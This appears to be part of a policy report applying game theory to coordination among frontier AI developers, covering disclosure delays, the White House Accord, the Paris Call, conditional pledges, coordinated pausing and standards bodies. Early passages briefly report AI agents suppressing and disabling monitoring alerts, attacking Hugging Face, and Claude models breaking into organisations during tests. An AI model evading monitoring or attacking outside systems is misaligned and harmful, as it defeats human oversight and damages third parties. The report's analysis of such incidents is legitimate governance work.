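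Published reports can quickly change what is known about a company's safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described monitoring that would rapidly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model, and said it used similar monitoring internally. About a month later, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A rival that had become more confident in OpenAI's safeguards in September therefore had reason to lower its confidence in October. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the later findings, which rivals might otherwise never have learned.

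Some policies contain exceptions. OpenAI commits to considering every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it will treat an update as unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This saves work on a report that will soon matter less, but it could leave an outdated report as the main public account of a model people still use. The framework's provisions on outside testers are looser still, since OpenAI says only that it "may" seek their input.

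Other exceptions depend on how a company reads its own rules. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had classed as High for cybersecurity. If the group was right, OpenAI had also broken SB 53, which had made companies' frameworks legally binding the month before. The claim came from a campaign group, not a court, so it does not establish that OpenAI broke its policy. But it shows that outsiders can still disagree about whether a company has complied with a binding text. Rivals need to predict how OpenAI will apply its thresholds, and such a dispute makes that harder.

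### How late the news arrives

In 2026, news of this kind took from a day to several months to reach rivals. The table lists each delay, measured from the event to its public disclosure.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest tests |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 3 days; 8 days |
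| OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra | 6 August | 7 August | 1 day |
| OpenAI restarts a large training run | 28 August | 1 September | 4 days |

Anadolu Agency reported that the misconfigured tests in the Claude incidents dated back to April. The dates for the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's later technical report and press coverage. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day.

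For most of the delay in attributing the Hugging Face attack, therefore, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. A shorter legal deadline for reporting would have made little difference, because the deadline under SB 53 runs from when a company discovers an incident. Better monitoring would have helped more. OpenAI's framework lists the press and regulators among the sources from which it may learn of an incident, which is realistic but means that outsiders may sometimes know first.

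The delay over the training run was short and probably harmless, but it concerned the kind of conduct that matters most for joint restraint. A rival that was holding back its own training because it believed that OpenAI's run was still on hold would have been mistaken for four days.

Test reports have also been late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. SB 53 now requires a company to publish its report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. But rivals still see little of what happens before release, which is when the Hugging Face attack took place.

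### When publication creates common knowledge

When OpenAI named Astra a Critical model, the announcement was close to what game theorists call a public signal. It was major news, and every leading AI company was bound to notice it and knew that the others would too. The companies could therefore treat OpenAI's statement that Astra was at its highest level as common knowledge. But they did not have even mutual knowledge of whether the safeguards were good enough or whether another company would have used the same label.

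Small changes to policies attract much less attention. OpenAI lists material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* in a changelog. Suppose it lowers one of its standards and each of three rivals independently has a 70 per cent chance of noticing. The chance that all three notice, which would make the change mutual knowledge, is 34 per cent. Even then, each would be only 49 per cent confident that the other two had seen it. If the change made the news and was as hard to miss as the public notice in the earlier example with four developers, that confidence would be 90 per cent. A group of companies with a cutoff of 2/3 could rely on one another to have read the change only in the second case, even though the text is equally public in both.

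The published version of a developer's safety rules may be out of date. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to publish a material change, the same limit that SB 53 sets. If it made three such changes in a year and used all 30 days each time, the public version would be out of date for about a quarter of the year. Rivals know about this delay, so they can't be completely sure that the rules they are reading are in force. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gave them a more specific reason for doubt when it reported that OpenAI had said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Everyone could then know that the thresholds might change, but not what the new ones would be.

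Two companies can also draw different conclusions from the same signal, which breaks one of David Lewis's conditions for common knowledge. After OpenAI's pause, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, which cites the news site TechCrunch, Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any security incidents. One rival might conclude that both companies slowed down because they take the danger seriously, while another might see two unrelated decisions that are little help in predicting what either company will do next time. If each rival thinks the other has drawn the second conclusion, neither can count on the other to slow down in response.

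Shared measurements would leave less room for interpretation. In its November proposal, OpenAI suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. It published figures showing how its own models had improved. But InfoCom, again citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories. They also miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, so rivals can see that OpenAI's models have improved but cannot place their own on the same scale.

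## Joint pledges and promises that depend on rivals

When a company publishes a safety policy on its own, it cannot be sure which rivals have read it. A joint pledge removes much of that doubt, because the companies make the promise together. The political scientist Michael Chwe studies public events such as festivals, royal processions and advertising in *Rational Ritual* (2001). People at a ceremony hear what the speakers say and see that everyone else hears it too. Chwe argues that ceremonies work largely by producing this common knowledge, and he uses the idea to explain features that otherwise look wasteful. Speakers repeat themselves so that each listener can be sure the others have caught the words. Many meeting places seat people in an inward-facing circle, where they can see one another paying attention.

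In September 2026, the heads of six companies signed a one-page safety accord with President Trump. Because the accord was published, each company could see every signature and know that the others had seen them too. Six private letters to the White House with the same wording would have left each company unsure what the others had promised.

### What a signature reveals

A public signing makes the words of a promise common knowledge, but it may reveal much less about what the signatories intend. Robert Aumann pointed this out in 1990, using a game with the same structure as the testing game. A developer that plans to rush gets 3 if its rival tests and 2 if its rival rushes, so it wants its rival to test. A developer will therefore promise to test whether or not it plans to, and its rival learns nothing from the promise.

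People in lab experiments are more trusting than this argument implies. Gary Charness tested the argument in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) and found that players who exchanged messages before choosing mostly reached the better outcome. When players chose before sending their messages, much of the benefit disappeared. Stating an intention may make people more likely to carry it out, although it is unclear whether this holds for a company with a board and investors.

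A promise reveals more about a developer's intentions if breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose breaking a pledge lowers a developer's payoff by 1.5 points through lost customers or fines. A developer that signs and then rushes gets at most 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, while one that refuses to sign and rushes can still get 2. Only a developer that intends to test would therefore sign. But this works only if others can tell when a developer has broken its pledge, so it matters whether the pledge specifies something outsiders can see.

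### From Seoul to "pacing"

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep risk below those thresholds.

Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework on time. In March 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published policies. One of the 12, xAI, had published only a draft, which it finalised in August. The promise to hold back a dangerous model matters far more, but rivals can rarely check it, since each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has stayed below them.

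Later appeals were more direct about speed. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. Such letters can show people that a view they thought unusual is widely shared, but a company's leaders decide how it acts. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

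His rivals answered in public. According to a September 2026 report by the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he noted that Meta had held back a model of its own.

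Of these replies, Altman's pledge was the most useful to a rival, because it named a step that Anthropic could later check. The exchange did less for a joint slowdown. Suppose Anthropic would slow down only if it were at least two-thirds confident that OpenAI, xAI and Meta would all do the same. Being 90 per cent confident in each would be enough, as in the earlier example with three rivals. If Zuckerberg's reply lowered the figure for Meta to 60 per cent, the chance of all three slowing down would fall to 49 per cent, and Anthropic would not slow down. OpenAI and xAI could make the same calculation, and each would know that the others had also read Zuckerberg's reply.

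### The White House Accord

On 29 September the president and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four "layers" of controls and audits, and to regular meetings to develop common standards.

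The accord's original text contained no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which quotes the White House statement. SpaceX attended in place of its subsidiary xAI.

| Layer | Promise in September | Date set in December |
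|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure they do not hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
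| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January |

The dates make parts of the Accord much easier to check. If five companies name an auditor by the end of December and one does not, all six will know which company missed the date. They will know less about what the auditors do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. The National Law Review adds that companies need not publish the audit reports and that the text does not define who counts as independent. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and a rival would see only that both had hired an auditor. The commitment on boards is weaker still, because a company can satisfy it by aiming to hold a meeting, even if the meeting never happens.

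The Accord also has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review notes that it creates no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still described the agreement as "nonbinding" after the December meeting.

### Vague promises and established companies

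AI Central, an opinion newsletter, makes two complaints about the Accord. One is that it is empty. By the newsletter's count, the text is 308 words long, and it contains less than the signatories had publicly demanded earlier that month. The newsletter also argues that each signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, a careless company could sign as easily as a careful one, and signing should not change a rival's opinion of either. The December agreement weakens this complaint a little, since the White House would have little need to set a deadline for forming teams if suitable ones already existed, though the deadline would also be easy to meet.

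The newsletter's other complaint is that the Accord protects established companies. According to the Accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would then have to build what the six already have. AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has described the companies' safety campaign in similar terms. The newsletter's two complaints are consistent only if the vague text later becomes a detailed law, because a small company can ignore the Accord without penalty while it remains voluntary.

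The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the Accord but shares some of the worry, noting that small and future developers had no say in it. It says a voluntary promise lets companies adapt as the technology changes and avoids the problems of government licensing. It also argues that a public promise could be enforceable, because the FTC might punish companies that break it. In a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg called the commitment to controls and audits "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence.

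Cato's argument about the FTC affects whether rivals should believe the signatures, because a fine would make breaking a promise expensive. But the threat would be weak if the FTC missed most breaches. If it caught only one in four, a penalty of 1.5 points would take less than 0.4 points from a developer on average. Signing and then rushing past a rival that tests would still yield about 2.6 points after that expected penalty, more than the 2 from refusing to sign, so rivals would again learn little from the signature. Cato also asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and without an answer the FTC might struggle to prove any breach.

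### The Paris call

A meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November produced a wider pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains several commitments that could help rivals learn about one another. The signatories agree to work on a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make test reports easier to compare. Developers promise to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use.

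Qualifications weaken many of these commitments. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could comply without changing anything. They promise to be able to shut a model down but do not say under what circumstances they would. They recognise the value of stronger arrangements for sharing news of serious incidents between companies, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies did not agree on shared risk limits, and that the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

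Early versions of the Paris declaration differed in both signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. In the Canadian version, the areas that need urgent results are transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". According to the Canadian page, the statement was still being updated, which may explain the differences. But a signatory that read one version could not be sure that another signatory had agreed to the same text.

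The absences were more serious. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta also did not sign, and neither list includes xAI or Nvidia. BetaKit doubts how much the pledge can achieve without the two leading AI powers. The table shows how the signatories have changed since Seoul.

| Company | Seoul, 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
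|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes, after the summit | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three. A company can refuse to sign for several reasons, including dislike of the host. Google and Meta had also accepted outside audits in Washington six weeks earlier. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI cannot use the Paris call to predict what Google will do.

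### Promises with conditions

None of these pledges depends on what rivals do, but the executives' wish to slow down seems to. An obvious way to express that wish is a conditional promise, "I test if you test." Such a promise does not by itself ensure that anyone tests, because two developers can both make it and both rush without breaking it.

The promise works better with a starting date and a rule for stopping. Suppose both developers begin a ten-week test period on the same day, and each has promised to continue for as long as the other does. If one rushes, the other finds out after two weeks and rushes too. If the payoffs of the testing game are proportional to time, the developer that kept its promise gets 0 for two weeks and 2 for eight, an average of 1.6. The one that rushed from the start gets 3 for two weeks and 2 for eight, an average of 2.2. Joint testing is still worth 4. The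 belief cutoff falls from 67 per cent to 18 per cent because a developer whose rival rushes now tests alone for only two weeks.

The same promise can change the type of game. In the prisoner's dilemma version, rushing alone brings 5, but if the rival responds after two weeks, rushing averages 2.6. That is less than the 4 each developer gets when both hold back, so they face an assurance game. If the rival took eight weeks to find out, rushing would average 4.4 and the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma.

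OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards under certain conditions involving rivals. Announcing the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm rigorously that the danger had changed and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

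Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A rival can keep OpenAI's exception from applying by using good safeguards, but it can help Anthropic meet its condition for pausing only by falling behind. If three companies with Anthropic's rule were a few weeks apart, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause, even if all three wanted to. The rule makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to rush, since pausing alone in a close race is the outcome worth 0 in the testing game. Anthropic is also free to do more than the policy requires, and it delayed training by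 six weeks in the autumn.

Both clauses are also in tension with the promise the two companies made in Seoul, which contained no exception for rivals' conduct or progress. The companies could reply that the Seoul text let each company define its own thresholds.

### How a false alarm spreads

"I relax if you relax" can make a false rumour come true. Suppose two developers are both testing, and each is 90 per cent confident that the other is. Developer 1 then hears a rumour that developer 2 has cut its tests short. It would hear such a rumour 80 per cent of the time if the rumour were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false, so its confidence falls to 53 per cent. Developer 1 still thinks that its rival is probably testing, but its confidence is now below the 67 per cent cutoff, so it relaxes. Developer 2 sees this and relaxes as well, and developer 1 concludes that the rumour was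 right.

The risk grows with the number of developers. If each developer has a 5 per cent chance every quarter of wrongly concluding that a rival has relaxed, the chance of at least one such error in a year is 34 per cent with two developers and 64 per cent with five.

OpenAI's conditions would guard against some of this. Requiring rigorous confirmation should stop a company from acting on a rumour, and the promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage if the company acts on a mistake anyway. Suppose two companies both have safeguards worth 80 on some scale, and both have a clause like OpenAI's. One wrongly thinks the other has dropped to 50, so it drops to 55. The other sees this and drops to 60. The first company is now less protective than its rival and has to go back above 60, so the slide stops. If each matched the other instead, both would end up at 50. But this protection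 requires the companies to agree on which safeguards are stronger, and they have no common scale for that.

A public announcement stops rivals from imagining that OpenAI has relaxed more than it has. But it also means that every company learns at once that OpenAI has relaxed, and each knows that the others have heard.

### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which an alarm leads companies to do more for safety. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place, and the companies resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

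Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which leave a developer with different things to guess about its rivals.

| Version | Why developers pause | What a developer still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Whether rivals will report a failure, and whether they will pause |
| Collective agreement | They have agreed to pause under set conditions | Whether rivals test honestly and keep to the agreement |
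| Shared auditor | They have agreed to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | Whether rivals really stop work |
| Legal requirement | The law requires tests and pauses | How well the state enforces the law |

The shared auditor resembles the mediator who made coordination possible in the electronic mail game, because all the developers hear the same news from the same source. It also helps with another problem, which is that a company that must stop work if it fails its own test has a reason to choose an easy one.

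A false alarm here causes an unnecessary pause, which is safer than an unnecessary race but still has drawbacks. Suppose five developers each test four models a year and each test has a 3 per cent chance of wrongly showing danger. The chance of at least one needless pause a year is then 46 per cent, and companies might lose patience with the scheme. A trailing company would also have to stop work because of an ability that its own models may not have. Alaga and Schuett conclude that the scheme is promising but faces practical and legal obstacles, above all the risk of breaking competition law.

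### Contracts that wait for enough signatures

Even a company that likes such an agreement may be afraid to sign first. An assurance contract removes that fear, because it binds nobody until enough parties have joined. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, taking backers' money only if a project reaches its target. Similarly, several American states have promised to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote for president, but only once states with a majority of electoral votes have joined.

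For two AI developers, the contract could require full testing only if both sign, with penalties for breaking it. Suppose each expects the other to rush if the contract fails. A developer that signs gets 4 if its rival also signs and 2 if its rival refuses. A developer that refuses gets 2 either way. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, however unlikely the rival is to sign, so the belief cutoff disappears. This also holds in the prisoner's dilemma version if the penalties are large enough to deter a signatory from rushing to get 5.

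With more developers, it becomes difficult to decide how many must sign. If a contract among four developers needs all four signatures, one holdout can block it. If three are enough, the fourth developer may stay out and rush while the others are bound to test. It would have no reason to rush in an assurance game, but it would gain from rushing in a prisoner's dilemma.

A developer that is sure the contract will fail also has no reason to sign, since it gets 2 either way. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a small bonus to those who signed if too few others join. With a bonus of 0.1, signing a contract that fails brings 2.1 instead of 2, so every developer does better to sign. If they all sign, the organiser pays nothing.

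In Davos, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if everyone else agreed to one, which comes close to offering to sign such a contract. Companies would first have to establish that competition law allows it. A trusted third party could then collect signatures in secret and publish them all at once when there were enough, so no company would have to reveal that it was willing to slow down before its rivals had committed too.

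## Standards bodies and industry forums

Before competing developers can sign a contract to test fully, they have to agree on what full testing is. A technical standard can settle this by setting one vocabulary, one test procedure and one pass mark, so that a claim to meet it means the same thing from every company. General principles are much less specific. On 4 December 2026 King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with executives from six companies present, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), one of the principles is that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Two companies could accept this principle and still disagree about whether a particular model was safe to release.

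Frontier safety policies are more specific, but each company writes its own. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

In an earlier example, developer 1 fell just short of the belief cutoff because it doubted developer 2's test standards, thresholds and conduct. If both developers adopted one standard, only the doubt about conduct would remain. Developer 1 would then be 80 per cent confident that developer 2 would follow the standard, which is enough for developer 1 to test. With three rivals, it would be only 51 per cent confident that all of them would follow the standard. To reach the cutoff, it would need to be about 87 per cent sure of each, so somebody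 would probably have to check what the companies do.

### How a standard selects an equilibrium

Even without any checks, a standard can change what developers expect of each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked people to choose heads or tails and try to match a partner they could not talk to. Thirty-six out of 42 chose heads. Both choices paid the same, but heads was more obvious, and people expected their partners to think so too. Schelling called such a choice a focal point.

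Legislators have also settled on conspicuous numbers. The 2023 US executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model. No one has shown that models become dangerous at that threshold, but a legislator who reuses it can point to the earlier rule instead of having to justify a different number.

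A focal point can also lead developers to a poor equilibrium. Suppose the testing game has a third option, a light test that takes a few days and misses some dangers. The table gives developer 1's payoffs, and developer 2's are symmetric.

| | Developer 2 tests fully | Developer 2 tests lightly | Developer 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 tests fully** | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Developer 1 tests lightly** | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
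| **Developer 1 rushes** | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |

There are now three equilibria in which both developers do the same thing, worth 4 to each if they test fully, 3 if they test lightly and 2 if they rush. If a well-known body publishes a standard that requires only the light test, both developers may settle on light testing, which is better than rushing and easier to reach than full testing. A developer needs to be only 50 per cent confident that its rival will test lightly to choose light testing over rushing, whereas it would need to be 67 per cent confident that its rival will test fully to choose full testing over rushing.

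But once light testing is the norm, it is hard to leave. A developer that expects its rival to test either lightly or fully will test fully only if it is at least 80 per cent confident that its rival will too. At 75 per cent confidence, full testing has an expected value of 3.25 and light testing 3.38, so the developer tests lightly. A weak standard therefore helps companies that would otherwise have rushed, but could leave companies worse off if they would have reached full testing by themselves.

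A standards body can reduce this problem by replacing the standard on a date everyone knows, so nobody has to move first. The speed of revision matters because AI models change quickly. International standards bodies work by consensus and typically review their documents every few years, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025). A pass mark based on today's attacks could be far too easy by the next review.

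### What the existing bodies do

Four bodies or standards that AI companies already use, or are helping to write, work in quite different ways.

| Body or standard | Who runs or writes it | What companies provide | Who sees it | What happens if a company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | News of flaws, threats and worrying capabilities | Other members | The companies have announced no penalty |
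| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Commerce Department | Access to models, sometimes before release | Government testers and the developer; occasionally the public, in summary | CAISI can warn the developer, but its voluntary agreements give it no veto |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies write it; private firms certify companies | Evidence of how they manage AI | The certifying firm | The firm refuses or withdraws the certificate |
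| European standards for the AI Act | Committees of national delegates and experts | Evidence that high-risk systems meet the rules | The company's own assessors or an outside body; regulators on request | The company must show in another way that it complies, or risk a fine |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to work on technical evaluations and a public library of solutions. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum now says its mandates are to identify best practices, support research and help companies and governments share information. It deals directly with frontier testing, but it doesn't run a common test that its members must pass.

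In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. If one company reports a way to trick models into helping with a weapon, the others can check their own models before anyone exploits it. This could make some dangers common knowledge among members. Members learn less about one another's caution, because a company that reports nothing may have found nothing, searched less thoroughly or withheld what it found. Companies outside the Forum learn nothing unless members publish what they share.

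CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, comes closest to a shared tester. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Companies Commit to Pre-Deployment Safety Evaluations Through CAISI Partnership* reports that more companies have since made similar commitments, but FoxxeLabs is a minor website, so this is weak evidence. CAISI tests frontier models but has no public pass mark. A developer may therefore learn how its own model did without learning whether a rival's did better, or whether the rival fixed the problems CAISI found.

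ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management published in 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, keep records and correct failures. An outside firm can audit these procedures and issue a certificate, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025. But the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. One company could decide to halt when its model can help a novice make a weapon, and another only when it can help an expert, and both could be certified. A rival learns from the certificate that a company has a process for making such decisions, but not which capabilities would make it halt.

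The European standards are also mainly about management and documentation, although some cover technical matters such as accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing them for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that follows the finished standards will be legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can use the voluntary code of practice to meet until suitable standards exist. The code does cover frontier testing, but it leaves each company to set its own risk levels.

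### The planned Standards Authority

None of these bodies offers a frontier test with a common pass mark. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a body that would, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers under the oversight of a federal agency. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

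Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and nuclear technology, and for signs of deception. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* (2026) reports that the body would update its benchmarks every quarter, and that a "Frontier-class" model would eventually have to pass before entering the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if necessary.

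Reports of the proposal differ on how long before release companies would hand over a model. The Next Web says up to 30 days, while Fortune (2026) says at least 30 days. A 30-day maximum would let a company submit its model the day before launch, whereas a minimum would hold every company to the same delay, so none could gain by cutting it short.

Companies had their own reasons to want a clear passing standard. In June the Trump administration had used an export order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and weeks of negotiation followed without set rules, as The Next Web notes. OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 until the government approved it. A published standard would have given both companies a better idea beforehand of what would satisfy officials.

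The federal version of the plan soon stalled. On 20 July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

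On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the plan who said the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan adds that it would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports do not explain what the body could do to a member that failed a test, or who else would join.

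Hassabis hoped that the body would be running before the end of 2026, while The Information's sources expected a launch by then or early in 2027. One news aggregator reported a launch in early October, but accounts from early December suggest that the body was still only a plan. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) listed a self-regulator like FINRA among the ideas that policymakers and pundits had put forward, in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. Two days later, The National wrote that Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI work in August but remains Google DeepMind's chair, had called for international standards, but it did not mention a new body. A quiet launch is possible, but it would defeat much of the purpose, since developers can coordinate on a standard only if they expect one another to know about it.

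### What FINRA can do to a member

Copying FINRA's structure would not give the new body FINRA's powers. American law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA. FINRA can inspect a member's books, fine it, suspend its staff and expel it, and expulsion usually puts the firm out of business. FINRA also publishes its disciplinary decisions, so competitors and customers can find out when a firm has broken the rules.

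The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and reviews its punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to the SEC. They quote the former Treasury official Graham Steele, whose essay *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) allows self-regulators only a narrow role. They also cite Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation and sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with SEC oversight.

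The planned Authority would have no statute or agency behind it, at least at first. Suppose a careless developer joins, its rival trusts the membership and tests, and the developer then rushes. The developer gets 3 points, instead of the 2 it would get if it stayed out and both rushed. Expulsion would deter it only if being expelled lost it more than 1 point, or more than 2 if the body caught only half of such cases. A company that depends on cautious business customers might lose that much from bad publicity, but others might not. Only the government could impose the much stronger penalty of losing access to the US market.

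Giving a private body that power would raise a constitutional question. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) describes a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier on whether such a body could survive in court. Frazier starts from the premise that government lacks the capacity to detect the risks or judge the companies' safeguards. The Alpine ruling suggests that an agency would need to make the final decision on at least the harshest penalties. The agency would then need some of the expertise whose absence was the reason for using a private body.

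### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has tried a standard without real penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. The main American trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and worker safety. Members had to commit to the codes, but in the program's early years they assessed their own progress and had little reason to fear expulsion.

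Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law already required factories to report their toxic emissions, so they could compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996 without relying on the association's claims. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and type of business. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

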